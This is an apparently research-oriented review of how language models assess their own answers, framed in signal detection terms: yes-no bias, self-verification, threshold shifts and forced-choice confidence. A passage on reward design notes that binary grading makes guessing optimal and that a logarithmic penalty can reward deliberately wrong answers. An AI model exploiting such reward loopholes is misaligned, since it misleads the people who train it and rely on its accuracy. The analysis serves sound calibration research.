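Gemma's lean toward judging its answers right makes it miss most of its errors but has little effect on the overall accuracy of its verdicts. Since three quarters of the answers are right, about 82% of the verdicts are correct. A threshold in the middle would lower this to 80%, and the best possible threshold would raise it only to 84%. With the threshold in the middle, Gemma would catch 80% of its errors instead of 31%, but it would also doubt 20% of its right answers instead of about 2%.

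Other results from the same study suggest that 88% is too high. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.76, which by the area theorem predict 74% and 76% correct forced choices. But neither measure is the signal behind the yes-no verdicts. Gemma stated its confidence along with the answer rather than after reviewing it, and it had only ten phrases to choose from, so many answers must have received the same rating.

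The token probabilities of "Y" and "N" would be a fairer test. The probe's score is a rough substitute, because its correlation with those probabilities is 0.91. Its correlation with whether the answer was right is 0.46. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves with equal spread, a correlation of 0.46 corresponds to a d' of about 1.2 and a forced-choice accuracy of 80%.

### Why an extreme threshold makes d' fragile

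When a rate is near 100%, small changes in it have large effects on z. Raising the hit rate from 98% to 98.5% adds 0.12 to d', while raising it from 50% to 50.5% adds only 0.01. d' can also vary between samples. On the 1,000 questions that Kumaran and colleagues used to test the role of the line break, the intact model's d' was 1.17 instead of 1.67, which predicts 80% correct in a forced choice instead of 88%.

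The assumption of equal spread matters as well. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) checked it for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He used the average log probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence and plotted the ROC curve in units of z. The slope of the resulting line is the standard deviation of the evidence among wrong answers divided by that among right answers, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. On trivia questions, the slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral 7B to 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no further training as an assistant.

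Gemma's verdicts provide only one point on such a line, so its slope is unknown. For a slope s, the predicted accuracy is:

forced-choice accuracy = Φ((z(H) − s × z(FA))/√(1 + s²))

With s = 1 this is the usual formula. The published d' and c imply z(H) = 2.175 and z(FA) = 0.505 for Gemma, which gives the following predictions:

| Slope | Yes-no at c = 0 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 84% | 92% |
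| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 1.18 | 77% | 85% |
| 1.75 | 68% | 74% |

The slopes that Cacioli measured would move the forced-choice prediction by only three or four points. Lowering it to the 74% implied by stated confidence would take a slope of about 1.75, far outside his range. Unequal spread of the size he measured is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Gemma's second look probably draws on different evidence than its stated confidence does. But Cacioli's slopes describe answer probabilities in smaller models, and the slope for yes-no verdicts could be different.

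Errors in marking the answers can distort d' too. If a right answer is marked wrong, a justified yes counts as a false alarm. Cacioli's original marking program often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised the models' measured accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points and reduced Mistral's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79, which moved it from first to third of the four models for how informative its confidence was. In the Gemma experiment, GPT-4o and exact text matching marked 7% of the first answers differently, so marking errors may account for some of the false alarms.

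In the extreme case, which is common, a model gives the same answer to every item, so its verdicts show neither its sensitivity nor how far away its threshold is. When Laubrock raised the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%, the measured criterion did not move in 24 of 72 comparisons, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text in both conditions. Token probabilities can still rank the items in such cases, so they are worth recording even when a study needs only a yes or a no.

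### A model's own errors and those of others

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how models judge their own errors and those of other models. Six open models that process both images and text answered questions about medical images, then judged answers without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's. This held after the analysis allowed for differences in how readily models accept answers in general and how convincing their errors are. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

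The models did not know whose answers they were judging, so they may have misread the same image in the same way twice rather than favoured their own work. A second look would not correct that kind of error. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without showing them their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

Such errors can persist when a model uses its own judgments to revise its answers. After five rounds of answering and checking, the models still gave a wrong answer and judged it correct on 67% to 96% of the questions they had initially got wrong, depending on the dataset. They had corrected at most 6% of their initial errors.

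A stricter test of authorship inserts the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply and counts how often the model corrects it. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its "self-correction blind spot" is (80 − 28)/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before replying. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but did not use it. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

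This test measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted, which is different from answering a yes-no question. A model that continues after an error has not endorsed it the way Gemma did. The inserted errors also exaggerate the problem, because many are mistakes the model would not have made. The experiment established only a lower limit for the models' own errors, of which they could have caught at least 4% to 11%.

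Another model is often a better judge, but using a separate model does not guarantee a better judgment. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For Gemma's trivia answers, this works out at about six percentage points. In their experiments, the benefit was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

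Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the replies from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, the model has already checked its answer once and missed the errors that remain.

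The results also depend on how capable the reviewing model and the answering model are. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models of that year judge the steps of solutions to difficult mathematical problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors least often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also found them least often in Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4 judged nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it. All three found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude, the weakest of the three. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a lightweight second model was no better a reviewer than a model checking its own work. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, were 27.0% and 27.1%.

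### When self-verification is a useful signal

Asking a model to verify its answer takes an extra step, which is worthwhile only if the verdict adds something to the probabilities from the first step. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small open models and multiple-choice questions from two sets: ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. He compared the probability of "True" in the verification step with two scores from the answering step, based on the average and on the sum of the log probabilities of an option's tokens. The AUROC values for the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, illustrate the main result:

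| Confidence signal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Summed log probability | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Self-verification | 0.89 | 0.67 |

On the science questions, self-verification separated right from wrong answers best. If the model answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence, its error rate was 12% with self-verification, 15% with the summed score and 36% with the average score. On the questions about misconceptions, the summed score did better and needed no second step. A model that has learned a popular falsehood is likely to rate it as correct when asked to check it.

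Other models did worse. TinyLlama's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA, well below chance. A version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was at or below chance on both sets with the standard prompt. Presenting the task as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

The 0.89 may overstate how well self-verification works, because the models in this experiment did not write their answers. Phalod took the option with the highest average log probability as the model's answer, and this rule can pick an option that the model would not have given in a normal reply. As with the foils in the Gemma experiment, such errors should be easier to catch than those the model makes when it writes its own answers. The summed score also sometimes selected a different option, and Phalod evaluated it on its own selections,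 so the signals were not always tested on the same answers.

Even where self-verification improved the ranking of answers, it sometimes made calibration worse.

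## What makes a model lean towards yes or no

Gemma leans towards yes when it checks its own trivia answers, but other models lean towards no. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) gave twelve open models about 6,600 yes-no questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", and the right answer to half of them was yes. All twelve models leaned moderately towards no. Larger models usually leaned less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions leaned less than their base versions.

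Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found strong leans in both directions. They gave 29 models short puzzles about probability. One of them, for example, states that someone will probably attend a party and asks whether that person might attend. Their measure of bias is the accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes minus the accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. In terms of hits and false alarms, this equals H + FA − 1. A model that always answers yes scores +1, and one that always answers no scores −1. The 29 models ranged from −0.66 to +0.84, and the direction varied even within one family:

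| Qwen 3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.84 | +0.53 | −0.57 | +0.28 | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so most of these scores come from answers the models gave without reasoning first.

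The lean also depends on the questions and the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova tried to remove it by calculating the average log probability of "yes" and of "no" on 100 balanced questions and subtracting these averages from the model's later scores. On one set of reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply 91% of the time before the correction, which raised its accuracy from 59% to 88%. But a correction calculated for one model, prompt or set of questions rarely worked for another. It kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers between models, 10% between prompts and 22% between question sets.

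### A high threshold or a preference for a word

A model that answers no too often may require strong evidence before it agrees, or it may favour the word "no". Reversing the question shows which. Suppose a model answers no when asked whether using a tool is wise. When asked whether using the tool is a mistake, it should answer yes if it requires strong evidence in favour of the tool, but it will answer no again if it favours the word "no".

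*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses this method in FLIPACT, a test of whether models know when to act. The method could also be used to test self-assessment, which FLIPACT does not cover. Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and a tool, such as a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule scores the action from −3 to +3 according to how much closer it brings the situation to normal, and the right answer is yes if the score is above 0. The researchers fitted a curve to how often each model said yes at each score. The model's criterion, τ, is the score at which this curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model says yes less often than it should. Of the 21 models with a well-determined τ, 18 had a positive one.

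The researchers then asked 16 of the models three reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model favours the action. A preference for "no" makes a model look reluctant to act in the usual wording and eager to act in the reversed one. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "no", then:

τ in the usual wording = τ_d + b

τ in the reversed wording = τ_d − b

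The threshold τ_d is therefore the average of the two measured values, and b is half their difference. For Qwen3-14B, τ was 2.62 with the usual wording and averaged 1.46 across the reversed wordings. This gives τ_d = (2.62 + 1.46)/2 = 2.04 and b = (2.62 − 1.46)/2 = 0.58, so most of the model's reluctance comes from a high threshold.

GLM-4-32B looks almost identical in the usual wording, with a τ of 2.56, but its b is 3.42 and its τ_d is −0.86, so its apparent reluctance is a preference for the word "no". These values are rough because its τ in the reversed wording lies outside the range of scores, but the raw answers support the same conclusion. GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models said yes to 15–20% of the usual questions, and all but one of them said yes to only 9–26% of the reversed ones. The other twelve models remained reluctant to act after the researchers removed the effect of preferring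 "yes" or "no".

For self-assessment, the two questions could be "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?", with a "no" to the second counted as an endorsement. Gemma's c of −1.34 on its trivia answers could come from a low threshold for endorsing an answer or from a preference for "yes". The second question should give −1.34 again if the cause is entirely a low threshold, and +1.34 if it is entirely a preference for "yes". In the latter case, with the same sensitivity, Gemma would call 98% of its wrong answers wrong, but also 69% of its right ones.

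The reversed question has to be unambiguous. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", and "invalid" with "not valid". The wordings in each pair are logically the same, but a question with "not" can sound like a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 24% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 85% of those with "not", and its accuracy fell from 79% to 18%. Average accuracy across all 29 models fell from 52% to 34%. "Is this answer wrong?" is therefore a safer reversal than "Is this answer not correct?"

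People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. Some questions were neutral, such as "What kind of clause is this?" with the options "Valid" and "Void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", the last of which reverses the meaning of "no". In English, switching from the neutral question to the plain yes-no question increased the number of rejections by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

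The published counts don't support that conclusion. Braun compares "no" replies to the "disagree" question with rejections in the neutral version. But saying no to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the statement, so those replies should be compared with acceptances, which fell for all five models. A model that follows the meaning should say no to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions about each text, so its two counts of "no" should add up to the number of texts (3,394 in English).

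| Model | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" | Sum as a share of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 74% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 102% |

Four of the five models said no too rarely across the two questions, which suggests a preference for "yes". The fifth, GPT-4o, had almost no preference. All five rejected statements more often with either wording than in the neutral version. This could be a tendency to reject, but the neutral version always listed the accepting label first, so a preference for the first option could also explain the difference.

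### Position, word and verdict

Yes-no questions usually print "yes" before "no", so a model's apparent preference for one word may come partly from that word's position. Huang (2026) distinguished the two preferences in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 1.35 million separate requests. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the experiment measures the consistency of a model's verdicts, not their accuracy.

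Huang asked about the same course of action with "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Comparing the replies cancels out the model's actual view of the dilemma and leaves a bias that ranges from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Huang measured this bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. The average of the two values is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 with "yes" first, which Huang splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, so its bias with "no" first must have been −0.49. The model favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last.

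A model that leans towards "yes" may favour affirming whatever the question proposes, rather than the word itself. To test this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant the affirmative. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word in the yes-no version (−0.03), but it leaned towards affirming with A and B (+0.42). This bias persisted with other labels, such as numbers and symbols. More reasoning reduced it to +0.22.

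Huang argues that a balanced set of yes-no questions hides this pull towards affirming. But the yes-no measure combines the effect of the word with the effect of affirming, so a pull towards the word "no" would have to cancel the pull towards affirming almost exactly. The pull towards affirming may also be weaker when the labels are "yes" and "no". Either way, a bias measured with one set of labels may differ in size with another.

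The biases mattered most for dilemmas on which a model was almost undecided. A constant bias towards one answer rarely reverses a firm decision. In self-assessment, the wording of the question should therefore matter most for answers the model is unsure of, which are the ones a user most wants it to flag.

Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, without printed options. Two judge models from different families then classified each decision, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies. This method removes the printed words and labels from the question, but it adds the step of classifying the replies.

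### What moves the criterion in people and in models

An experimenter can shift a person's criterion by changing how common the targets are, or by paying for hits and fining false alarms. According to signal detection theory, these changes affect c but not d' because the evidence stays the same. Researchers have looked for equivalent ways to shift the criterion in language models.

#### Temperature

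Before drawing a token, the software divides the model's scores for all possible tokens by a number called the temperature. At a low temperature, it almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at a high one, its choice is more random. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature acts like a change in payoffs. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. Cacioli again used the average log probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence.

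Temperature changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. The AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and the highest temperature, depending on the model and the questions. The models did not know more at the higher temperature, and the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Changing the payoffs in an experiment with people leaves the items the same, but raising the temperature changes the answers themselves. It probably produces more wrong answers to which the model assigns a low probability, and these are easy to tell from right ones.

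Cacioli did not ask the models whether their answers were right, so the criterion in this experiment is a cut-off on answer probabilities, not a lean towards yes. If a model were asked about a fixed answer and only the temperature of its yes-no reply changed, the temperature would divide the log odds of "yes". An 80% probability of "yes" would become 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at a temperature of 2, while 50% would stay at 50%. A high temperature therefore adds noise to the replies, which lowers the measured d', and a low temperature can turn a slight lean into the same reply every time. Moving the threshold requires adding a constant to the log odds.

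#### Stated risks

Telling a model about the consequences of its response works more like a payoff. In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three tasks, each with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The prompt either said that one response carried a high risk or did not mention risk.

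GPT-5 shifted away from the risky response in all three tasks. Its c was below −0.6 when one response was risky and above +0.6 when the other was. For a model with a d' of 2 that is given equal numbers of each kind of item, moving c from −0.6 to +0.6 would reduce one response from about 65% of answers to 35%. The other two models usually shifted in the expected direction too, though sometimes only slightly.

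In most comparisons, d' did not change noticeably. The largest exception was a 41% difference in GPT-5's d' on a task where it had to detect a missing "the". A warning in the prompt may therefore change how a model processes an item as well as how much evidence it requires. The tasks also concerned sentences, not the model's own answers, so it is uncertain whether a warning about false endorsements would shift a model's self-assessments by as much.

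#### Instructed thresholds

A prompt can also state the threshold as a number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. They had first measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy.

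GPT-4o abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but it was too cautious throughout. From the fitted equation, one can calculate how confident it had to be before it answered half the time:

| Stated threshold | Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 65% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 99% |

The change from abstaining to answering was also gradual, so these figures describe a tendency and not a strict rule.

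In an earlier phase, the prompt gave no number but included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o then abstained on 57% of the questions, with an implicit threshold of about 77%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything, but the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 64% to 30%. Other models given the same warning had abstention rates from 27% to 82%. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

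A model can also barely respond to the threshold it is given. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Anyone using a stated threshold should therefore check that the model responds to it.

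#### Steering and further training

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can move the criterion directly. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added this difference to its activations, or subtracted it, while Gemma worked on new questions. This technique, called activation steering, changed Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59% to 54%.

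Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a change in confidence and a quarter to a change in the rule for abstaining. In signal detection theory, the two are hard to separate. If steering raises the evidence for right and wrong answers by the same amount, the result is the same as lowering the threshold.

FLIPACT found a steering direction by comparing a model's activations just before it said yes with those just before it said no, without using the correct answers. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, steering moved Mistral Small 24B's c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of cases in which it called the tool from 37% to 55%. Its accuracy fell by three percentage points. Steering had a significant effect in 11 of 16 models, but only four of them passed all the control tests, which included adding random directions of the same size.

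To make the change permanent, the researchers used distillation, training copies of four models to reproduce the token probabilities of their steered versions. In Qwen3-8B, this moved τ from 2.33 to −2.11. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models, although a small change remains possible in two of them.

Most of the shift changed sign when the researchers reversed the question, so on FLIPACT distillation had mostly strengthened a preference for "yes". But on two tests where "yes" was not a possible reply, the models also became more ready to act. In both models that the researchers checked, this shift was larger than the one produced by distilling from a model with an artificially raised probability of "yes".

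Steering isn't necessary if the token probabilities are available. When the researchers tuned each method on 50 labelled examples, adding a constant to the score of one reply worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons.

Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised sensitivity significantly only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, it moved the criterion, τ, instead. For example, it reduced τ in Qwen3.5-27B from 2.67 to 1.57 without making the model more sensitive.

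### How training can set the criterion

Two releases of Mistral Small both have 24 billion parameters, but τ is +2.18 for one and −1.10 for the other. The difference probably comes from their training.

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, even if the model is unsure which answers the grader will accept. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, so developers who compete on them have an incentive to build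 models that guess.

A reward for abstaining changes the threshold. If "I don't know" earns r points, the best policy is to answer only when p is greater than r. A penalty for errors has a similar effect. If a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns nothing, the best policy is to answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested the extreme case, in which expressing uncertainty earns as much as a right answer. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy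 on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. Under this reward alone, the best policy would be to answer only when certain, so either the training stopped short of that policy or another part of the training kept the model answering.

These rewards affect how confident a model must be to give an answer, not how confident it must be to say "yes" when later asked whether that answer is correct. A model that has learned to guess when unsure may also say afterwards that its guesses are correct, but the evidence for this is indirect.

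A reward can also apply to the model's confidence. This works if the reward is a proper scoring rule, which means that the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. In a method called RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced, the model gives an answer and a confidence q. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

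Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, and it also rises with p, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honest statements of confidence. With p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.40 for a stated confidence of 100% and 0.49 for a stated confidence of 70%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR as a response to the incentive to guess, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the confidence that models express while reasoning.

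Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome instead of its square. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 70% but only 0.30 for 100%, so the model does better by exaggerating. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently proposed rewards are not proper scoring rules, so they don't guarantee calibrated confidence.

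A logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so it can reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average by answering honestly, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the Brier version, the honest answer would earn 0.09 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

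Some models return a probability for each option instead of writing out a confidence. With a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, such a model does best by putting all its probability on the most likely option. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts from this reward the probability the model gave to the option it chose. A right choice made with 90% probability then gets a reward of 0.1, and a wrong one gets −0.9. On average, this trains the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

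Calibrated probabilities solve the threshold problem by letting the user choose the threshold. Someone who considers accepting a wrong answer as bad as rejecting a right one can accept every answer with a probability above 50%. But training for calibration may not carry over to new kinds of questions. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe AI trained its model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Jev returns a probability instead of text, so it cannot favour the word "no", but it still endorsed actions too rarely on FLIPACT.

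### Other differences from a human observer

People can become more cautious during a test if they notice that most answers are wrong or have just been penalized for a false alarm. A model that receives each question in a new conversation cannot adjust in this way. Servajean and Servajean tested their models like this, so any information about risk had to come from the prompt or from training. They suggest that presenting many items in one conversation could change the results. A test of how a model judges answers in long conversations should therefore use long conversations.

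In separate conversations, a model's earlier replies also can't influence later ones, so if it answers differently worded questions consistently, the consistency can't come from repeating its previous answers.

Researchers can't see the evidence behind a person's yes or no, so they infer it from many replies. With a model, they can often read the token probabilities and reset the threshold for a yes afterwards. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities, so researchers can only estimate the model's lean by repeating or rewording questions.

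A model may also have trained on the kind of question used in a test. Training on the right answers to about 1,200 FLIPACT questions raised accuracy on new situations and tools by 17 to 24 percentage points and brought the criterion close to zero, but the same models showed no consistent improvement in sensitivity on other tests of when to act. Likewise, a model that has practised answering "Is this answer correct?" could do well on that question without being better at recognising its errors when asked in another way.

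## Asking a model to choose between two

An evaluator can present a forced choice about a model's answers in two ways. In a question pair, the evaluator shows the model two different questions with the answer the model gave to each, and asks which answer it is more confident about. In an answer pair, the evaluator shows the model one question with two candidate answers, and asks which is correct.

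Suppose a model has named the capital of Australia and the year of an obscure treaty, and is then asked which answer is more likely to be correct. The answers are unrelated, so the model has to compare how reliable they are. Psychologists use this task, called a confidence forced choice, with people. The model can still take a shortcut. The treaty question is hard for almost anyone, and the model can pick the easier question without any insight into how it arrived at either answer.

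A question might ask a model to choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. A model that knows the capital will pick "Canberra", even if both answers came from someone else. If the model had earlier answered "Sydney", picking "Canberra" shows that it could recognize the right answer when offered it, but not that it doubted "Sydney" before seeing the alternative.

Question pairs and answer pairs also measure different things. The area theorem links a model's AUROC to its success on question pairs, while success on answer pairs depends on how well the model separates answers to the same question.

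### Comparing confidence across questions

In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) replaced confidence ratings with comparisons between two questions. They tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 datasets, which covered science, law, social science and common sense. They then paired every question with up to 15 others, chosen at random, showed the model both questions with the answers it had given, and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?"

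These choices can contradict each other, and they cover only some of the possible pairs. To turn them into one score per question, Shrivastava and colleagues treated the questions as players in a tournament and tried three rating systems:

- Elo, the system used in chess, adjusts the scores after each match. With the default settings, every question starts at 1,000 points, and when two equals meet, the winner takes 200 points from the loser. The winner should then win a rematch 91% of the time, so a second win would add only 36 points, while a loss would cost 364.
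- The Bradley-Terry model gives question i a probability of s_i/(s_i + s_j) of beating question j, and looks for the scores s that make all the observed choices most probable, with a small penalty on extreme scores.
- TrueSkill tracks the uncertainty of each score as well as its value.

The resulting scores rank the answers by confidence but are not probabilities of being right.

The main measure was the area under the selective accuracy curve, which is different from the AUROC. It is the model's accuracy on the answers it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose a model gives four answers and three are right. If it is least confident about the wrong one, accuracy is 100% for the top one, two and three answers and 75% for all four, which averages 94%. If the wrong answer ranks third, the average is 85%, and if it ranks first, 48%. Ranking the answers at random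 gives 75% on average, which is the model's plain accuracy. The measure therefore rises when the model knows more as well as when it ranks its answers better, and a gain of a few points can reflect a large improvement in the ranking.

Averaged over the models and datasets, comparisons scored 3.5 percentage points higher than direct ratings, in which the model gave its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a single reply. The gain ranged from 6.1 points for Llama to 1.1 for Claude. Comparisons also scored 1.7 points higher on average than self-consistency, a stronger method that samples 15 answers with ratings for each question and combines them. For Claude, self-consistency was ahead by 0.1 points.

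The AUROC, which ignores how many answers are right, gives a less favourable picture of comparisons:

| Model | Direct rating | Self-consistency | Comparisons (best system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Comparisons clearly beat direct ratings for all five models, but they beat self-consistency for only two. Most of their average advantage over self-consistency comes from Llama.

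Comparisons may have outperformed direct ratings for several reasons besides the forced choice itself. Direct ratings can be too coarse to rank answers. In earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same confidence of 0.9 to half of its answers across 12 datasets. Fifteen comparisons per question produce much finer scores, but they also take about fifteen times as many requests, so self-consistency is a fairer baseline than direct ratings. The model also gave its direct rating along with its answer, but made its comparisons after seeing the finished answers, which gave it a second chance to assess them.

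To find out how much the answers matter, the researchers hid them from GPT-4o and asked which of the two questions was harder. The area under the selective accuracy curve fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below the direct ratings. Seeing its answers therefore helped GPT-4o, but some of the drop may have come from asking about difficulty instead of confidence. It is also hard to judge from the 81.9% how much signal remained, because ranking the questions at random would already give a score equal to GPT-4o's overall accuracy.

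Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice lowered the score to 86.8%, and in the worst cases the model invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Comparisons did best on most of the science sets, while self-consistency usually did best on common sense. On college chemistry, for example, Llama scored 75% with comparisons and 49% with self-consistency, but on a set of commonsense questions it scored 87% with comparisons and 92% with self-consistency.

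### Ratings and choices from the same model

No published study appears to have asked a model both yes-no and forced-choice questions about its own errors. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) comes closest, but it used numerical ratings instead of yes-no questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered single questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. For pairs of questions, it had to choose which one it was more likely to answer correctly before answering both.

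They scored the ratings by AUROC, and the choices by how often the model picked the question it went on to answer correctly, counting only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. By the area theorem, the two numbers should agree if the model uses the same evidence in both formats and has no preference for a position. These are the results before any extra training:

| Questions | Ratings (AUROC) | Choices |
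|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
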